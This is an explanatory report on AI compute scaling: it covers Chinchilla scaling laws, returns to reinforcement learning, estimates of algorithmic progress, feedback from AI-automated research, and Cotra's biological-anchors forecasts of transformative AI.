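Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of different sizes on it and looked for the size with the lowest loss. As compute increased, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grew equally fast, so ten times the compute should make both about 3.2 times larger. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

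To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on the same compute budget. The rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens gives:

- Chinchilla: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- Gopher: 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

A more detailed count for Gopher gives 5.8 × 10^23. Chinchilla beat it on nearly every test.

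### How little the error falls

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that this fit was wrong, because the fitting software had stopped too early and the published exponents were rounded. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

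where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For Chinchilla, the two avoidable terms are 0.082 and 0.075, which gives a loss of 1.974. If N and D both grow 3.2-fold for every tenfold rise in compute, the formula reduces to roughly

L(C) = 1.817 + 0.157 × (C ÷ 5.9 × 10^23)^(−0.18)

| Pretraining compute, FLOP | Predicted loss | Avoidable part | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
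| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 1.974 | 0.157 | – |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 | 0.104 | 2.7% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 1.8% |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.863 | 0.046 | 1.2% |

Each step removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Going from the first row to the second raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. A perfect model would reach 16.2 per cent.

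These percentages depend heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has a lower floor of 1.69 and gives a fall of 3.5 per cent for the first step instead of 2.7. Without a floor, the formula gives a fall of 11 per cent for every step. The last row of the table also extrapolates the fit a long way. It uses a thousand times as much compute as Chinchilla, which itself used about 200 times as much as the largest budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different results.

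The advice on balancing model size and training data is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after varying the original analysis, and *Cerebras-GPT* reports that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was also nearly optimal on a different dataset.

### From prediction error to ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, including many that are easy for any model to predict and many that are unpredictable. A wrong digit in a calculation ruins the answer but hardly affects the loss. Differences in error rate have a larger effect on long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake in one per cent of steps finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, and one that makes a tenth as many finishes it 90 per cent of the time. A small fall in loss could therefore bring a large gain in ability, or almost none, depending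 on which tokens the model predicts better.

Chinchilla and Gopher are a useful comparison because they were trained with equal compute. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss only 1.3 per cent above Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0. On BIG-bench, a broader collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. By the same formula, Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data was worth about 2.3 times as much compute, so the equivalent of roughly doubling compute raised scores by eight to eleven points. Some of that gain may be due to a better training algorithm, which DeepMind introduced at the same time. The gains were uneven, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

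Benchmark scores depend on more than compute. GPT-3 took about half as much compute to train as Gopher and scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, 16 points lower. The extra compute should have improved Gopher's loss only slightly, so its data and training methods probably mattered too.

Benchmark scores correlate with training compute across many models, and Epoch AI relies on this to infer a model's undisclosed compute from its scores. Developers have had some success predicting the results of larger runs. According to Lockwood, researchers predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments that used 0.1 per cent of its compute. Forecasts based on past progress have been less accurate. In 2021, 73 skilled forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

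### GPT-4.5 and the move away from pretraining

In late 2024, press reports began to claim that scaling no longer brought worthwhile gains. Anthropic had removed a mention of its planned Claude Opus 3.5 from its website, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that scaling laws are only "empirical regularities". He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2024).

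The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm the doubts. According to Transformer, the model probably took three to ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. OpenAI later quietly retired GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

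GPT-4.5's reception is weak evidence that the scaling law had failed. Under the corrected formula, even ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by only about 1.5 per cent, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's loss. By then reinforcement learning offered more improvement for the same compute, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that scaling up pretraining was only on hold until those gains ran out.

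Grok 4 suggests that a model's quality depends on more than compute. Transformer described it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that its developer had tried to make up for weaker algorithms by spending more money.

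### Scaling reinforcement learning

RL compute started very small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch put the model's RL compute about level with its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that RL growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the pace of training compute as a whole.

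Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for RL. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, spending over 400,000 GPU-hours on the whole study, and measured how often it solved problems it had not trained on. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, a model trained with a tenth of Cmid has made 9 per cent of the possible gain. A tenfold increase in compute raises that to 50 per cent, a second to 91 and a third to only 99. The gain from a tenfold increase therefore depends on where on the curve the developer starts. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the run's results up to 100,000.

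The ceiling depended on the training recipe and the model. Changing the final layer's arithmetic to 32 bits raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports from the same study that a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A larger pretrained model can thus make RL more productive, which is one reason not to treat pretraining and RL as competing approaches. The experiments reused one set of about 53,000 problems, so they don't show where the ceiling would be with more varied tasks.

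### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares RL with letting a model reason for longer. Ord took his data from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale.

o1's score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much RL compute. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. The o3 chart is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord concluded that using ten times as much RL compute raises scores about as much as letting the model generate three times as many tokens.

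He then extended the comparison to pretraining. Earlier studies estimated that using 100 times as much pretraining compute, roughly the step between GPT generations, improves a model as much as using 1,000 times as much inference. RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same improvement, so matching that step would take 1,000,000 times as much RL.

This inefficiency added little to total compute while RL was a small part of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL could no longer be scaled up cheaply.

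One critic, replying to the forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, argued that RL raises the level at which extra reasoning stops helping. An older model given 100 times as many tokens would still fail at tasks that a model with more RL can do, so RL compute and inference compute are not interchangeable. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that developers must then pay for that reasoning in every answer. He argued that a subscriber who pays about a dollar a day will not pay a thousand for a model that uses 1,000 times as much inference. The critic answered that such a model could do longer tasks, for which customers would pay far more.

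Another reply offered a reason why the slope might improve. Models tend to write longer attempts as RL proceeds. In DeepSeek's R1 training, attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the gain from each tenfold rise in compute, but developers can limit the effect by capping the length. They can also spend more on varied tasks, which they had less reason to do while compute for RL was cheap. The same reply includes a guess that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. On that guess, 10 times as much pretraining compute gives the same gain as 30 to 100 times as much RL compute, instead of 1,000 times.

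Ord's measurement of the slope looks sound for OpenAI's models on that kind of test. His millionfold figure is much weaker, because it multiplies two rough conversions and assumes that neither changes over six orders of magnitude. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes change the ceiling, which also suggests that charts from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to later methods.

### Did larger pretraining pay again in 2026?

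Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that pretraining was still "continuing to give us gains" and that RL gains were log-linear in training time, on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. Ord's charts have the same shape, but he and Amodei could still disagree about how many points each tenfold increase adds. Amodei gave no figures in that answer, and his company raises money on the expectation of such gains.

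Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) analyses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. The article's figure of eight months comes from Anthropic's steepest estimate, which is based on the jump between two models released two months apart.

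The cause of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic attributed it to human research without giving details, while outsiders have inferred that it came from larger pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is among those who guess that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, and he thought that larger or better pretraining explained much of the gain, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, is consistent with that explanation.

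The next release also suggests that a larger model caused the jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend. If better research methods alone had caused the jump, they should have helped Opus 4.7 as well, although Anthropic may not have had time to apply them. But according to the same article, 10^27 FLOP is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts, so a jump of this kind could be a single step up in size and not the start of faster progress. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run does not settle the question either, because a developer can enlarge a run with more RL alone.

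### What to expect from ten times more compute

The gain from a tenfold increase in training compute depends on what the compute is used for. The AIME figures below are based on the charts Ord used and apply only to the steep middle of the curve.

| Use of the compute | Likely gain from ten times as much | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | loss 1 to 3 per cent lower; perhaps half a step between GPT generations | 3.2 times as much text, and a model about three times as expensive to run |
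| RL | about 16 points on AIME | total training compute 5.5 times higher if RL already equals pretraining |
| Inference | about 30 points on AIME | ten times as much for every answer |

More training compute most reliably lowers pretraining loss, as long as developers have enough good text. It is less certain how much lower loss improves a model's abilities. "Half a step between GPT generations" describes what happened up to GPT-4, and judging by GPT-4.5, customers may not value such a step if another method offers more. The RL figure could be too low if training recipes improve, or too high for a model that is already near its ceiling.

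If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a tenfold rise takes about 17 months. Before Mythos, Anthropic's models gained roughly 19 points on its index in that much time. If the company's compute grew as fast as the industry's, that gain accompanied a tenfold increase in compute. But better algorithms, more RL and longer reasoning also contributed, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to separate the effects.

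## How much progress comes from better algorithms rather than more compute?

Better algorithms and training data probably account for about half of the growth in frontier models' effective compute, and larger training runs for the other half. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. The two sources of growth may also depend on each other, because some of the most important algorithms give their full benefit only in large training runs.

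### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train last year, and a new method matches it with a third of that. Algorithms have then improved threefold. A developer who spends the full 10^25 FLOP on the new method gets a model as good as last year's method would have produced with 3 × 10^25. Researchers call that larger number effective compute:

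effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

"Algorithm" here covers the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of training data, so some researchers prefer the term "software progress".

If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models, and algorithms improve threefold:

- After one year, effective compute has grown 5 × 3 = 15-fold.
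- After two years it has grown 15 × 15 = 225-fold, of which a factor of 25 comes from compute and a factor of 9 from algorithms.
- A developer still using the old algorithms would need nine times as much training compute to keep up.

Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so logarithms give the fairest way to divide the credit. Algorithms contribute ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 41 per cent, of a fifteenfold increase. The share changes slowly even when the rate of algorithmic progress changes a lot:

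| Algorithms improve each year | Effective compute grows each year | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (no progress) | 5x | 0% |
| 3x | 15x | 41% |
| 6x | 30x | 53% |
| 10x | 50x | 59% |
| 50x | 250x | 71% |

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line through them, whose slope is the rate of progress. Few models have both a known compute figure and comparable scores, so the line is often fitted to only a handful of points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme case with just two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12,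 or about 240 million, in a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a language model predicts text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score had halved every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, the source of the widely used figure of threefold. They also found that added compute had contributed more than algorithms to the overall gain.

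The economist Parker Whitfill objected that their model assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. But developers with more compute often have better algorithms too, so a statistical fit can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress as much as nine times slower.

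Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) a year, or about six.

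The result depends heavily on k. If compute buys little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each, gave very different answers:

| Recipe | k | Improvement per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

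On the same scale, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year, just over half of the total. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

### Why catching up looks faster

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper applies the line-fitting method to models from 2023 to 2025, using a different index of benchmark scores. At the median capability level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the levels, with weights the author chose by judgement, gave about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. For the following year,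 the author forecast a smaller fall of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

These figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls, and later developers have advantages that the first did not. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's performance and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. The usual accounting leaves out the compute spent on the parent, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold improvement in algorithms, but it doesn't help a developer surpass its best model. Multiplying fivefold compute growth by 60 would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast the frontier moves. Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models for this reason.

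Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress in these estimates. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, often written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Better data probably explains part of the gap between the similar designs and the implied gain, but measured differences between plain web datasets are modest. In one large comparison, most older datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency.

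Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Higher scores on recent benchmarks can also come partly from inference compute. The threefold estimate is based on how well models predict the next word in a text, which captures little of what reinforcement learning adds.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
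| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x (about 2x to 5x) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | leading models, many benchmarks | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | best guess for all stages of training | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | matching a level already reached | 16x to 60x |

Epoch AI's tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho, who led both of the earlier studies and calls his evidence "pretty shoddy". An estimate that algorithms improve severalfold a year seems reasonably safe. Anything more precise depends on which definition of progress a forecaster needs. For effective compute at the frontier, the relevant estimates are threefold to tenfold a year.

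### Which improvements need large training runs?

Multiplying compute by algorithmic progress assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models and removing improvements from the past decade one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the newest design would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the standard language model before the Transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

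The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to typical training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP:

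- Replacing LSTMs with Transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Balancing model size and data by the Chinchilla rule saved another 3.7.
- All the other improvements they counted saved 2.6.

Together these gains multiply to about 3,400-fold. The first two account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on how much compute is used. The threefold estimate implies a gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, about 6.5 times as large, and better data may explain some of the difference. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips.

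The factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation. It assumes that a pattern seen in tiny LSTMs, trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, holds over five further orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but hardly any time on large LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort. The work covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For example, in mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the model. A series of ever larger models of this kind becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the series is always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero. The yearly gain over LSTMs comes from growing compute and requires no new inventions.

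Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme formula to show what this could mean for a developer whose compute stops growing:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 20 adds nothing more. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a hard limit, but the formula shows how algorithmic progress could stall soon after compute does, which would matter a great deal for forecast dates.

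Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, more optimistically, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute kept growing and they had little use for other kinds. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do. Progress from better data may also depend less on scale. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved a lot during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

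### Can researchers replace compute for experiments?

Even an algorithm that works at every scale needs testing. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Experiments and trial runs already use most of a laboratory's research compute.

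Whether compute limits research depends on how well extra researchers can stand in for it. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the result. If both matter equally, a standard formula for research output R is

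R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. Suppose both start at 1, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed:

- With σ = 2, research output grows 30-fold.
- With σ = 0.5, it grows 1.98-fold, and no amount of extra labour could raise it beyond twofold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In its basic model, compute and labour are substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, they are complements. The second seems more realistic if Paino is right that small tests mislead, because useful experiments would then need more compute as AI models grow. But data from four companies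 cannot settle which is right, and nobody has yet run an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of staff and compute.

### Could AI systems do the research on fixed hardware?

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could expand its research staff by running more copies of a model. Better algorithms would make those copies more capable or reduce the compute they need, which would speed up research again. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, calls it a "software intelligence explosion" if this loop makes progress accelerate. Hardware limits would then do little to stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

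Whether algorithmic progress speeds up without more chips depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of total research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the research effort the same chips can supply, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Most assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they would be about twice as high if it grew tenfold instead. But they may also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than research, which would make them too high.

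The laboratories say that their models already speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures, all of which the companies reported about themselves in 2026:

| Company | Self-reported figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. |
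| Anthropic | Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models of 2025. |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. |

None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and OpenAI's 100-fold rise probably began from a very small share. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month in autumn 2026.

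Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to ask whether the loop could already sustain itself, meaning that progress would accelerate with human staff and compute held constant. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per capability point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. The figure of 6.5 comes from the historical relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

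Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was still of almost no benefit to engineers. If researchers have become four times as productive since then, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent (ln 4 ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

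Their conclusion depends on the threefold rate of algorithmic progress. Keeping their other assumptions and changing only that rate and the productivity gain gives the following values, where anything above 1 would be self-sustaining:

| Researchers' productivity gain | Algorithms improve 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic's self-report) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

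With Anthropic's figure, the loop would pass the threshold once algorithms improved about sevenfold a year, which is within the range of current estimates. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers, it would fall well short even if algorithms improved tenfold a year. Research effort has also probably grown more than threefold a year since laboratories began using coding agents heavily, which would lower every number in the table. Scale-dependence would lower them too, because the 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. The conclusion looks right for now, but the margin is small enough that a few months of better models could change it.

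In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of leading models, team members Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Other models of the loop leave the same question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how far AI can replace human labour in research, and leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments to later work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that fast progress does not prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and that a self-sustaining loop could begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

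An acceleration could also end early. Suppose that training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate the compute used in that stage, the total falls by only half and the gains stop. An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. They found the first savings cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors continued to find improvements at about $2,500 for each one per cent.

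That task is small and well defined, so it may be a poor guide to how agents would perform with a whole laboratory's compute. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish what they spend on AI agents, human researchers and experiments, because outsiders have almost no data on spending on agents. With those figures, outsiders could estimate how much each input adds to research, and whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold the agents back.

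## How do forecasts turn compute into a date for transformative AI?

A compute-based forecast combines an estimate of the training compute needed for transformative AI with a projection of the compute developers will have. The forecast date is the year when the projection reaches the estimate. The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, gave a median of about 2050. The same method gives about 2030 with the growth rates researchers have measured since then, mainly because algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected.

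### A simplified forecast

Suppose that training a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^35 FLOP. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 that year. Better algorithms lower the requirement every year, but it is simpler to keep it fixed and project effective compute instead. With fivefold growth in training compute and threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the date is

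year = 2020 + ln(R ÷ S) ÷ ln(g)

where R is the requirement, S the starting compute and g the growth per year.

- R ÷ S is 10^35 ÷ (3 × 10^23), or 3.3 × 10^11.
- The natural logarithm of that is 26.5, and ln 15 is 2.71.
- Dividing gives 9.8 years, so the date is about 2030.

| Requirement, FLOP | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 7.2 | 2027 |
| 10^35 | 9.8 | 2030 |
| 10^38 | 12.3 | 2032 |

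At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by only about two and a half years.

In this example, reaching 10^35 in 2030 would also require a training run of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, with better algorithms making up the remaining factor of 47,000. That run is ten times as large as the one Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030.

### The six biological anchors

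Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one is the hardest input to estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing a brain. The question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors.

Three of the anchors assume a neural network of roughly brain size. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, and she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She measured this per subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). At about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, the model would have 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is then

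training compute = F × H × D

F is the 10^16 FLOP that the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. D is the number of data points, each one horizon long. Cotra assumed that D grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 2 × 10^13 for a model of this size. With a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, the product of F, H and D is about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, close to her median of 10^31 for short horizons.

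Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, and she thought short horizons could be enough to automate customer service calls or routine coding. But some abilities, such as learning a new profession, may show their value only over months or years, as they did when evolution selected for them in humans. So she used three ranges of horizon lengths, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year.

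The other three anchors start from different biological quantities:

- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. This anchor gives the model that many parameters but keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so by the same reasoning a model that learns video games as quickly as people do should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had built one.
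- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, had read as much text as a person could in about a hundred lifetimes.
- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time since the first neurons, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, their nervous systems did 10^41 FLOP.

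Cotra then assigned no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019. If that much compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. These changes removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

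The weights in the table show how likely she thinks each anchor is to be right. The last column uses the 15-fold growth from the simplified example.

| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Weight | Date at 15x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2026 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2029 |
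| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2032 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2035 |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% | – |

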